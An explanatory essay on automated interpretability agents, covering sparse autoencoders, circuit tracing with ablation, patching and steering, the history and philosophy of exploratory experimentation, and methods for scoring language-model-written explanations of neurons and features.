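# Automated interpretability agents as machines for exploratory experimentation

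## What do automated interpretability agents study, and how?

An automated interpretability agent is a system in which a language model runs experiments on another neural network, called the subject model, to explain how that network works. The agent proposes what some part of the network does, chooses an experiment to test the proposal, and revises it based on the result. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe the internal steps a trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Developers design only the training process, which produces these steps. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that a person understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets that person predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it, such as controlling it more precisely.

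### One sentence inside a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, one layer after another. From the final list at the last token, "is", the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

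Neurons do part of the updating. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers at one token and passes the sum through a simple function. The result, called the neuron's activation, is high on the inputs the neuron responds to and at or near zero on most others. But a neuron works at a single position in the text, and here the answer has to appear at "is" while the clue is at "Dallas". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads as carrying information from one position to another. Each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much it draws from each earlier token.

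Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single concept such as Texas or capitals. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own weighted combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but they seldom interfere with each other because any one text contains only a few of the properties.

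Sharkey and colleagues were already unsure in early 2025 whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful, and other researchers raised further doubts in 2026. It is still the reason many researchers stopped going through neurons one at a time and went looking for the combinations. Their usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the subject model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In symbols, it approximates a list of activations x as

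x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each f is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that direction is present on this input. Training penalises two things at once: the gap between x and its reconstruction, and the total size of the f's. The second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. Each direction is a feature, and its f is the feature's activation.

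Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studies autoencoders in which fewer than 60 features are active at a time.

Training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. To learn what feature 24625 in one layer of the open model Qwen3-4b represents, somebody has to look at when it activates and describe what they find.

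Lindsey and colleagues used named features to test whether, in the Dallas example, the model works out "Texas" on the way to "Austin" or has simply memorised the completion. They found the features with a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation of a layer of neurons instead of reproducing its activations. The model turned out to do some of both. Features for Dallas raise the activation of features for Texas, which join features for "capital" in raising features that promote the word "Austin". There is also a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. Together these features form a circuit, which is a set of connected components that carry out one task. The components can be features, neurons or whole attention heads. The diagram of the Dallas circuit is heavily simplified, and the example is one of the method's successes. The method gave its inventors satisfying insight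 for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The researcher's tools

The simplest way to find out what a unit does is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the unit most, and look for what they share. Lindsey and colleagues arrived at labels such as "Texas" this way. The method takes little effort and is widely used, but it can badly mislead. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. The method also tends to produce plausible interpretations of directions chosen at random.

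One remedy is to write new inputs. Suppose the top passages for a feature all mention Texas. A researcher can try a passage about Houston that never names the state, a passage about Texas hold'em, and a passage about Oklahoma, and see which activate the feature. The top passages are limited to what happened to be in the corpus, but new inputs can distinguish between two descriptions that fit those passages equally well.

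Both tools concern what activates a unit, while the logit lens concerns the model's output. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies its internal state by a fixed matrix to get a score for each word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to an internal state partway through the layers, which shows which words would score highest if the model stopped there. Researchers also apply the matrix to a single unit's contribution to see which words it promotes. Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, though no simple description covers the inputs that activate it. The logit lens misses a unit's indirect effects through later layers.

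Researchers use several kinds of intervention to detect indirect effects and to distinguish causes from correlates. In each, they change an activation while the model is running and observe what happens to the output.

- **Ablation** removes an activation, most simply by setting it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version and pushed features below zero. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely moved, and the model answered with the capitals of other states.
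- **Activation patching** replaces an activation with the value it had on a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running "the capital of France is" with an activation copied in from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about which country is in question. Patching cannot detect what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.
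- **Steering** switches a direction on, or turns it up, while the model writes, so that the researcher can watch how the text changes.

In the most telling experiment on the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be unexpected if it had only memorised the Dallas sentence.

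Few sciences allow as much freedom to experiment as the study of neural networks. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. Experiments on a network are therefore easy to run, and researchers spend their time deciding which of the countless possible experiments are worth doing and putting the results into words.

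### Why researchers automated the work

There are far too many features for people to label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026; results first published in 2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on a middle layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. At one minute per feature and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need more than 280 years to label the largest dictionary. A minute per feature is also an optimistic estimate. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic reports that it fires on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well as English, so an annotator who reads only English would see only part of its behaviour.

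Open dictionaries have grown to a similar scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, with up to a million features per dictionary at selected layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides about 80,000 features for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, about five million in total. Labelling by machine costs little by comparison. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their pipeline costs $200 per million features, so labelling the 34 million would cost about $6,800.

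Circuits pose a different problem. The published ones are small, but explaining them takes scarce expertise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects circuits from earlier studies that have between 8 and 64 attention heads, and one also includes a few blocks of neurons. Researchers have to form hypotheses about each component, design experiments to test them, and usually go through several rounds of revision. A single circuit has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time. Sharkey and colleagues add that this loop is the least formulaic part of the job. Researchers go by intuition until they are satisfied, then publish the final description and mostly leave out how they reached it. Anyone who wants to automate the loop therefore has few written records to copy from.

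### Three degrees of automation

Systems differ in how much of the work the language model does. It does the least in one-shot labelling, which OpenAI researchers applied to the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023. In Paulo and colleagues' version, the language model Llama 3.1 70B receives 40 short passages on which a feature activates, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a brief description of what the passages have in common. People choose the evidence in advance, so if the passages fit two descriptions equally well, the model cannot find out which is right.

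*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed loop to test and revise explanations of a feature. A language model first writes four candidate explanations based on the ten passages that activate the feature most. For each candidate, the system writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the candidate is correct, feeds it to the subject model and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or rewords the explanation, or tries another test. It repeats this process until it has settled every candidate or run out of turns.

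Feature 24625 of Qwen3-4b shows how SAGE's loop can correct a label. The existing one-shot label described the feature as a detector of English negative contractions in "n't", a natural guess from a list of examples. SAGE tried "won't" and "don't" and measured zero activation. The feature responds to the ending of "can't", with occasional activation elsewhere. Han and colleagues call their system agentic, and its language models write their own test sentences, but every experiment consists of feeding in a text and measuring the activation.

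An automated interpretability agent in the full sense also chooses the kind of experiment. An early example is MAIA, which researchers at MIT helped to build for networks that process images. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how MAIA starts from a question, such as what a certain neuron activates for. It can fetch the images that activate the neuron most, generate a new image from a written description, or edit an existing one, and it uses each result to decide what to try next. Haklay and colleagues' agent studies circuits in language models in the same way. Its tools are much like those human researchers use, namely attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching, and it may write its own prompts. It made about 14 tool calls per component on average.

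A system can be partly a fixed loop and partly an agent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a language model decides which of several specialised subagents to call, but each subagent follows its own pipeline. The important distinction in any given system is between the decisions its designers made beforehand and those they left to the model.

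The more of those decisions a model makes, the more the research depends on the quality of its explanations. Nobody can check millions of explanations by hand, so other language models do most of the checking. Philosophers of science call experiments exploratory when they do not set out to test an existing theory, and often count new concepts as their main product. A language model learned its vocabulary from human writing, and the network it studies may well use distinctions for which that writing has no term, so it is an open question whether exploration by a machine can still produce new concepts. Even if the machine's explanations are accurate and its concepts are new, they may sit in a database that nobody reads, and it is then unclear whether people still understand the network.

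## What makes an experiment exploratory?

Most famous scientific experiments tested a prediction. Arthur Eddington observed stars near the sun during an eclipse to learn whether their apparent positions shifted as general relativity or Newtonian theory predicted. *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology* (Elliott, 2007) cites this as a clear case of a non-exploratory experiment. Eddington had a precise question and knew in advance what either answer would mean.

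*Entering New Fields* (Steinle, 1997) uses the term "exploratory experimentation" for the experiments scientists run when they have no theory of a subject, or even the concepts to state one. Without reliable words for the phenomena, they cannot state a hypothesis, design a test of its prediction, or say whether the result agreed with it.

Exploratory experimenters in Steinle's sense still work systematically, and they follow a handful of guidelines:

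- They vary many conditions of the experiment.
- They separate the conditions that the effect cannot do without (indispensable) from those that only alter it (modifying).
- They look for stable rules, often of the form "if this, then that".
- They look for concepts in which to state the rules, and revise the old concepts or make new ones where the old ones fail.
- They strip the set-up down to what the effect needs, so that the rule is easy to see.

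The fourth guideline makes this more than careful trial and error. Concepts in this sense involve fewer assumptions than theories. For example, sorting effects into electrical and magnetic ones by their observed characteristics requires only concepts, not a theory that some hidden emanation causes them all.

### Electromagnetism in 1820 and 1821

In July 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted discovered that an electric current in a wire moves a nearby compass needle. Physicists across Europe easily repeated the experiment with a battery, a wire and a needle, but they had much more trouble describing the result. They were used to thinking of forces as attractions and repulsions, but the needle turned to lie across the wire rather than moving towards or away from it. It turned the opposite way if the wire ran below it instead of above.

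*Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), which opens Steinle's book on the episode, describes the early reports of the effect. Their writers used compass directions to give the positions of the battery and the experimenter, which often took half a page. Each description covered only one experiment, so the physicists could say nothing general about the effect even though it was perfectly repeatable.

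André-Marie Ampère, a mathematics professor in Paris who was new to electricity, started work in September 1820 and arrived at his basic concepts in about three weeks. He kept the idea of attraction and repulsion but applied it to tiny elements of electric current, which in his theory pull or push on one another along the straight line between them. Michael Faraday, a largely self-taught laboratory assistant in London, entered the field a year later and had access to one of the best-equipped laboratories of the time. He went on to develop a framework of electric and magnetic lines of force, in which nothing acts at a distance.

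The two frameworks had so little in common that physicists could not compare them directly. Ampère's was fully mathematical, and Wilhelm Weber extended it in 1846. Faraday's covered a much wider range of phenomena, from chemical decomposition to the effect of magnetism on light, but most contemporaries who knew of it found it nearly unintelligible. It began to become clearer to them only in the late 1850s, when James Clerk Maxwell started to put it into mathematical form. Which framework was better became one of the main debates in physics for the rest of the century.

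Within about a year, one discovery that anyone with a battery could reproduce had led to two incompatible vocabularies, even though Ampère and Faraday knew something of each other's work. Experiments limited which concepts they could use but did not determine the choice. The choice also lasted, and Steinle calls such periods formative because later researchers use the resulting concepts to ask further questions and no longer revise them.

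Scientists tend to leave the exploration out of their published papers. They write up their results using concepts they did not have while they were working, and readers cannot easily tell. Historians had missed Ampère's exploratory phase altogether until Steinle reconstructed it from previously unknown papers that Ampère wrote during those weeks. Interpretability researchers also sometimes publish a finished circuit without describing how they arrived at it.

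### The frog's bug detector

Haueis (2022), in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience*, divides concept formation into three steps. Researchers first give the new term an operational definition, based on what they do and measure in the experiment. Then they check its significance by comparing the experimental conditions with those outside the laboratory. Finally, they use their tools to fix its reference, the physical thing or activity it picks out. One of Haueis's two main cases is a labelled neuron.

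Before 1959, physiologists who recorded from a frog's optic nerve used small spots of light as stimuli and sorted the cells by whether they responded to light going on, going off, or both. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues thought that laws found this way could be true but misleading, because the nerve's anatomy made it implausible that its fibres only signal changes of brightness at points. They decided to show the frog as wide a range of things as they could, including things it would eat, things it would flee from, and geometrical figures, still and moving.

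The researchers placed an electrode in a single nerve fibre and used a magnet behind an aluminium hemisphere to move objects, such as a dull black disc, through the frog's field of view. They varied the object's size, shape, speed and path, and the overall lighting. For one group of fibres, a convex shape was indispensable, and other shapes drew no response. Size was a modifying condition, because convex objects less than one degree across drew a response in some contexts but not in others. The rule was roughly that when a convex object enters the region a fibre responds to, the fibre fires until the object leaves. The old terms "on" and "off" cell did not describe such a fibre, so the researchers called it a convexity detector. They also published the minimal conditions for the response.

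At this point "convexity detector" meant only that the fibre responded to certain shapes in a certain apparatus. To see whether that mattered to a frog, the researchers moved a fly-sized object in front of a photograph of a frog's habitat, and the fibres responded strongly. When they moved the photograph instead, the fibres did not respond. Haueis also considers how the set-up might have distorted the result. Damp gauze held the frog still, but frogs also sit still in damp places while they look for food. A drug that steadied the recordings did weaken the responses, though the frogs moved and fed normally afterwards. With this support, the label changed to "bug perceivers", which is a claim about what the fibres do for the animal.

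The third step needed new tools. The group developed microelectrodes tipped with platinum black, which it needed to record properly from these fibres. Electron microscopy then showed that earlier workers had undercounted the fibres in the nerve by a factor of 30, and revealed a small kind that lacks the usual insulating sheath. Together, the two tools linked the name to these small fibres. They also gave the researchers another reason to explore widely, because nobody knew what would make the newly found fibres respond.

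Researchers do not always complete all three steps. In 2001 Marcus Raichle and colleagues defined the brain's "default mode" by their measurement that, in a person at rest, every area of the brain takes up about the same fraction of the oxygen that reaches it. They could argue that this balance matters outside the scanner, since some diseases of the brain's blood vessels upset it. But their scanner was too imprecise to identify the activity that maintains the balance, so Haueis judges that the term's reference remained open. The paper still changed brain imaging, which shows that a concept can be very influential before anyone knows exactly what it refers to.

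A label on a unit in an artificial network conflates the same three claims. Calling a feature "Texas" may mean that it activates on a set of test passages about Texas, that it plays the corresponding role when the model processes ordinary text, or that this direction is the right object to name. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons or directions are the right objects to name, so the third claim is not trivial, even though every neuron and feature in a network has a number.

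### Instruments that measure thousands of things at once

Lettvin's group recorded from one fibre at a time. In *Exploratory Experiments*, Franklin (2005) considers how research changes when an instrument can take thousands of measurements at once, and compares two yeast studies. Both looked for changes in gene activity over the cell cycle, the stages a cell goes through as it grows and divides.

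In 1981 Lynna Hereford and colleagues measured the messenger RNA (the working copy that a cell makes of a gene) for histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. They already knew that histone levels vary over the cell cycle and wanted to learn how the cell regulates them. They used a Northern blot, which measures one kind of messenger RNA and can take more than a day. In about two decades, biologists working this way found roughly 100 genes whose activity varies with the cell cycle.

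In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues used DNA microarrays, glass slides that can take 25,000 measurements at once, to measure nearly all the messenger RNA in the cell at intervals through the cell cycle. They made about 400,000 measurements and found about 800 genes whose messenger RNA levels vary over the cycle. They had not singled out any gene beforehand.

Franklin explains the difference in terms of efficiency. An experimenter with a narrow instrument, which takes only one or a few measurements per trial, will mostly find nothing if guided by curiosity alone. A hypothesis improves the odds, and this may explain why scientists so often start from hypotheses better than anything in the logic of testing does. With a wide instrument, almost any change to the system will affect something the instrument records, so it is practical to explore without a hypothesis.

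A wide instrument alone is not enough, though. The physicist George Darwin, a son of Charles, reportedly recommended an occasional crazy experiment, such as blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning. On Franklin's account, Darwin lacked both a wide instrument and a background theory for identifying which of the infinitely many possible experiments might be relevant.

Wide instruments, as Franklin describes them, are the closest precedent for automated exploration of neural networks. Some take thousands of measurements in parallel, while others take one at a time but fast enough to collect a great many. Recording a million features on a passage of text is an example of the parallel kind. An agent that runs one experiment after another on component after component is closer to the fast sequential kind.

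This precedent is limited when it comes to concept formation, because Spellman's group already had the concepts of gene, messenger RNA and cell cycle. Its survey sorted genes by a property biologists already understood. Franklin points out that this differs from Steinle's case, where experimenters lack a conceptual scheme as well as a hypothesis. Franklin compares the survey to making a map. The group used it to find similarities in the stretches of DNA that control the 800 genes, and proposed that these similarities explain why the genes behave alike. It also put the data online, and other laboratories used them to study questions the group had never thought of. None of this required a new vocabulary on the scale of Ampère's or Faraday's.

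### Does exploration have to be free of theory?

Ampère and Faraday started with very little theory, while Spellman's group started with a great deal. To count both as explorers, Franklin distinguishes two kinds of theory. The theoretical background is the general knowledge of a field, such as how cells make messenger RNA. A local theory concerns the particular objects under study, such as histones. In Franklin's view, exploratory experimenters can rely on any amount of background theory, but they don't use a local theory to direct their experiments. The philosopher Ken Waters took a similar position.

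Colaço, in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation* (2018), rejects this distinction, arguing that exploratory experiments can also rely on local theory. The counterexamples come from transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses from a coil to induce electrical activity in the brain. One group of researchers predicted that slow pulses to the right frontal lobe would relieve depression by correcting an imbalance between the two lobes, and tested the prediction. Another group stimulated the prefrontal cortex of depressed patients under four protocols, with different coils and intensities, to see which factors were associated with improvement. This group predicted no particular result and called its study exploratory, but its reason for aiming the coil there was a local theory that activity in this part of the brain affects depression.

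Whether an experiment is exploratory therefore depends on how researchers use theory. The second group used a theory to choose where to look and did not set out to test it. Karaca (2017) extends this point to ATLAS, a large experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists relied on theories of the phenomena they were looking for when they chose which data to keep. Karaca argues that they were still exploring, and that the exploration even helped them test predictions. Mättig (2022) disagrees in *Classifying exploratory experimentation*, requiring that an exploratory experiment have no theory of its target.

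Colaço's version seems the better guide for interpretability. Hardly anyone starts studying a feature with no idea of what it might be, and a language model certainly doesn't, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. A prior guess does not stop the work from being exploratory unless the experiments could only show whether that guess is right.

### One category or many?

The label "exploratory" now covers very different kinds of research. Elliott came to the problem through nanotoxicology, the study of harm from very small particles. Toxicologists usually expect harm to increase with the mass of the dose, but a smaller mass of nanoparticles can do as much damage or more if its total surface area is larger. Since nobody knew which properties mattered, an expert group recommended measuring more than a dozen, including size, shape, charge and porosity, across many tissues.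 Elliott proposes classifying exploratory experiments by their aim, the role theory plays in them, and how researchers vary the conditions.

| Case | Aim | Role of theory | How conditions vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism, 1820–21 | Find rules and form concepts | Very small | One investigator alters the set-up |
| Yeast genes, 1998 | Find patterns across all genes | Background knowledge | One instrument measures nearly everything |
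| Nanoparticles, 2005 | Find rules, resolve an anomaly, develop methods | Background knowledge, plus an old rule to correct | Many laboratories, wide instruments and simulations |

A category this broad might include almost every experiment. Elliott answers that it excludes experiments like Eddington's, though even those may depend on a lot of exploration beforehand, for instance to get the instruments working.

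Jutta Schickore made a more damaging criticism in 2016, which Beauchemin and Staley (2024) describe and try to answer in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*. A follower of Karl Popper could accept every historical detail about Ampère and Faraday and still say that exploration is how scientists get the concepts for their hypotheses, and that only the later tests bear on whether the hypotheses are any good. If so, the word "exploratory" describes a stage in the history of an idea and doesn't explain why anyone should believe the result.

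Steinle replied that the distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it is of little use for understanding how concepts form. Beauchemin and Staley agree, but think this leaves unexplained how exploratory results become credible. In their account, researchers constantly use their instruments, theories and data to get results, and constantly criticise both the results and the means by which they got them. The biologist Jean Brachet, for example, located nucleic acids inside cells with several techniques and checked each technique against the others to rule out artefacts. These checks gave grounds for believing the results, even though Brachet was not testing a theory of what nucleic acids do.

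Beauchemin and Staley also give up the idea that one can recognise an exploratory experiment by its procedures. Their main case is a type of search at the Large Hadron Collider in which physicists look for any significant departure from the predictions of the standard theory of particles, without a particular rival theory in mind. Its purpose is plainly exploratory, but physicists perform the same tasks when they look for a specific predicted particle. The two kinds of search differ in what physicists are trying to find and which errors they most want to avoid, and these differences shape their choices throughout.

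This is a reasonable answer to Schickore, but if procedures don't determine whether an experiment is exploratory, a log of an agent's experiments won't show it either. Two agents could run the same twenty tests on a neuron, one to confirm a label and the other to find out whether any of the available labels fit. To tell them apart, we would have to know what result would have made each agent change its approach.

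### Exploring and searching through old data

In psychology, "exploratory" has taken on a weaker meaning. After many published findings failed to replicate, reformers asked researchers to register their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Any analysis that researchers thought of only after seeing the data then counted as "exploratory", which was acceptable if they honestly labelled it that way. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research*, object that this reduces exploration to whatever is left over when a test goes wrong. They argue that nobody sends explorers to the Arctic without a plan or equipment, and that there is no reason to think misused statistics will reliably lead to discoveries.

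In real exploration, they propose, researchers vary the conditions of an experiment or model systematically, and they do so while it is still unclear how far existing concepts apply. Reanalyzing a finished data set need not involve either. Somebody collected those data to test a particular hypothesis, so they cover only what that hypothesis made interesting, and the hypothesis may have been a poor one. Thorough explorers also report dull and negative patterns, not just striking ones.

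The same objection applies to one-shot labelling, because the language model cannot vary the passages it is given. The "n't" label that SAGE overturned came from one-shot labelling.

### A checklist for exploratory work

Philosophers will probably go on arguing about where the category ends. They agree much better on what people do when they explore well, and a short list can serve as a standard for machines too:

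1. **Choose what is worth exploring**, using existing theory to direct attention without letting it dictate the possible results.
2. **Vary many conditions systematically**, including some that the current best guess treats as irrelevant.
3. **Separate the indispensable from the modifying**, and reduce the set-up to what the effect needs.
4. **State stable rules**, and keep the negative results.
5. **Revise the concepts** when the rules do not fit the available terms.
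6. **Check that the concept matters** outside the conditions that produced it.
7. **Establish what the concept refers to**, and cross-check with methods that could fail in different ways.

Researchers can do some parts of exploratory experimentation very well without doing the others. The yeast survey was outstanding at variation but had little need to revise its concepts. An agent that tests thousands of inputs and always reports in the vocabulary it started with would be doing valuable exploration of the kind Spellman's group did, but it would not be revising its concepts as Ampère and Faraday did.

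## How does a language model explain a neuron, and how is the explanation scored?

Language models explained neurons before they could run experiments on them. MILAN (2022), an early system for image networks, uses the image regions that activate a neuron. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, MILAN picks the description with the highest mutual information with those regions, which favours descriptions that fit them much better than they fit images in general. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied one-shot labelling to text. They also devised an automatic way to score the explanations, and most later scores are versions of it or attempts to fix it.

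### Explain, simulate, compare

The network under study was GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The much larger GPT-4 did the explaining, in a procedure that Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out in detail:

1. The researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with a number beside each. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation.
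2. A second call to GPT-4, the simulator, received only the explanation and some new excerpts. It predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The researchers computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

EleutherAI, an open research group, discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", similar to a "don't stop" neuron that Bills's team had found in GPT-2. To see how the score behaves in an invented example, suppose the simulator has to predict this feature's activations for six tokens from one of two faulty explanations. The narrow one is "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", and the broad one is "the word 'stop'".

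| Token | Real | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop (after "don't") | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| won't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop (after "won't") | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| stop (in "bus stop") | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With a for the real activations, p for the predicted ones and a bar for an average, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

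This gives 72 / √(79.5 × 80) ≈ 0.90 for the narrow explanation and 75 / √(79.5 × 150) ≈ 0.69 for the broad one. The broad explanation's score is fairly high even though it is wrong about every bus stop. If the sixth token is left out, its score rises to 0.97, the same as a correct explanation would get, because the two can't be distinguished on the remaining text.

The choice of test text therefore matters a lot. Neurons activate rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues often scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, a method called top-and-random scoring. The random excerpts penalise some broad explanations, but few of them will mention a bus stop.

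Bills and colleagues also defined a more direct test, the ablation score. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They compared this with the change when they used the neuron's average activation instead. A score of 1 means the simulated neuron is a perfect substitute, and 0 means it is no better than the average. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

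### What GPT-4 made of GPT-2

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons of this kind, in 48 layers of 6,400. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the neurons with high-scoring explanations were not very interesting. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the team tried the method on larger subject models.

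Lee and colleagues changed the format of the evidence, replacing the list of tokens and numbers with ordinary text followed by a list of the most activating tokens. This cut the length of the prompt by more than half. It improved the explanations written by GPT-3.5, the weaker model, but made no significant difference to those written by GPT-4.

Another way to raise the score is to explain a direction in the model's activations instead of a single neuron. Bills and colleagues started from a random direction in GPT-2's activations, had GPT-4 explain it, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely. They repeated this several times. In layer 10, directions found this way had an average score of 0.718 on top-and-random text, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The procedure finds directions that GPT-4 can easily describe, which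 may not be the ones that matter most in GPT-2's computation.

An explanation may score low because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern, or because the neuron is polysemantic and no short explanation fits. OpenAI raises a third possibility, that the neuron represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. This case would interest an explorer most, but a low score doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

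### Training the explainer and the simulator

In 2024 the research organisation Transluce moved from prompting general-purpose models to training models specifically to explain neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explained all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron can output positive or negative numbers, so it got one explanation for each sign.

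The most effective change was to write many explanations and keep the one that scored highest. For one neuron in the last layer, candidates included "mentions of stability, reliability" (score 0.08), capital letters such as "A" and "B" (0.28), and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" (0.86). The first two are sensible guesses from a handful of examples, but they scored poorly on held-out text. The gains shrink quickly as the number of candidates grows.

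Scoring so many candidates required a cheap simulator, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to output an activation for each token directly. They had no accurate explanations to train it on, so they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to rank further candidates, and trained the final simulator on the highest-ranked ones. For the explainer, they had GPT-4o-mini write 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned it on the best ones. The explainer then wrote 25 candidates for each explanation in the database. The whole process cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

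On 100 neurons, the machine's explanations scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The average in Bills and colleagues' original work was 0.151, but that work used a different subject model and different text, so the comparison is loose. The comparison with the expert is fairer but still uneven. The expert, one of the paper's authors, could check explanations against the simulator and revise them, but tried only about three per neuron, while the machine tried 25. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written explanations. With a simulator that lacked this training, the gap narrowed, with the machine averaging 0.38 and the expert 0.34.

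So machines had matched this expert at writing explanations that a simulator can use. It is less certain that people can use them equally well. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activations that a human reader would not see, and give higher scores to explanations that use such wording. Even so, the approach has lasted, and Transluce offers a later simulator that scores explanations of features by the same correlation.

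### Cheaper scores

A simulator has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues, who built the open-source pipeline Delphi, argue that this is mostly unnecessary for SAE features. A feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of the relevant passages, so the main thing to predict is whether it activates at all. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts text into activating and non-activating. The broad explanation "the word 'stop'" catches every activating passage (high recall) but also many others (low precision), while the narrow one has high precision but low recall.

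Delphi has five scores, and the scoring model's task is different in each:

- In detection, it reads the explanation and a few passages and picks out the passages that activate the feature. EleutherAI's version draws activating passages from every tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations count as well as strong ones.
- In fuzzing, the passages come with some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marks are on the activating tokens. In the wrong examples, the marks are on other tokens chosen at random.
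- In surprisal scoring, it estimates how probable a passage is after reading the explanation, and again after reading a fixed dummy explanation. A good explanation raises the probability of activating passages more than that of others.
- In embedding scoring, a small model converts the explanation and the passages into lists of numbers. The explanation then works like a search query, and activating passages should come out closest to it.
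- In intervention scoring, the researchers steer the subject model with the feature while it writes. The scoring model then estimates how much more probable the explanation is given the steered text than given ordinary text.

For surprisal and embedding scoring, the final score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also computes detection and fuzzing scores this way.

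In intervention scoring, researchers also have to control how strongly they steer the model, because strong enough steering makes any model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that shift the model's output probabilities by the same average amount.

The savings are large. These are their estimates, at 2024 prices, for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

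| Score | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs a model's probabilities for its prompt tokens, which providers of the best commercial models did not give. Embedding costs only about $50 because it uses such a small model. Surprisal scoring is also cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues give no price for intervention scoring, which requires running the subject model again.

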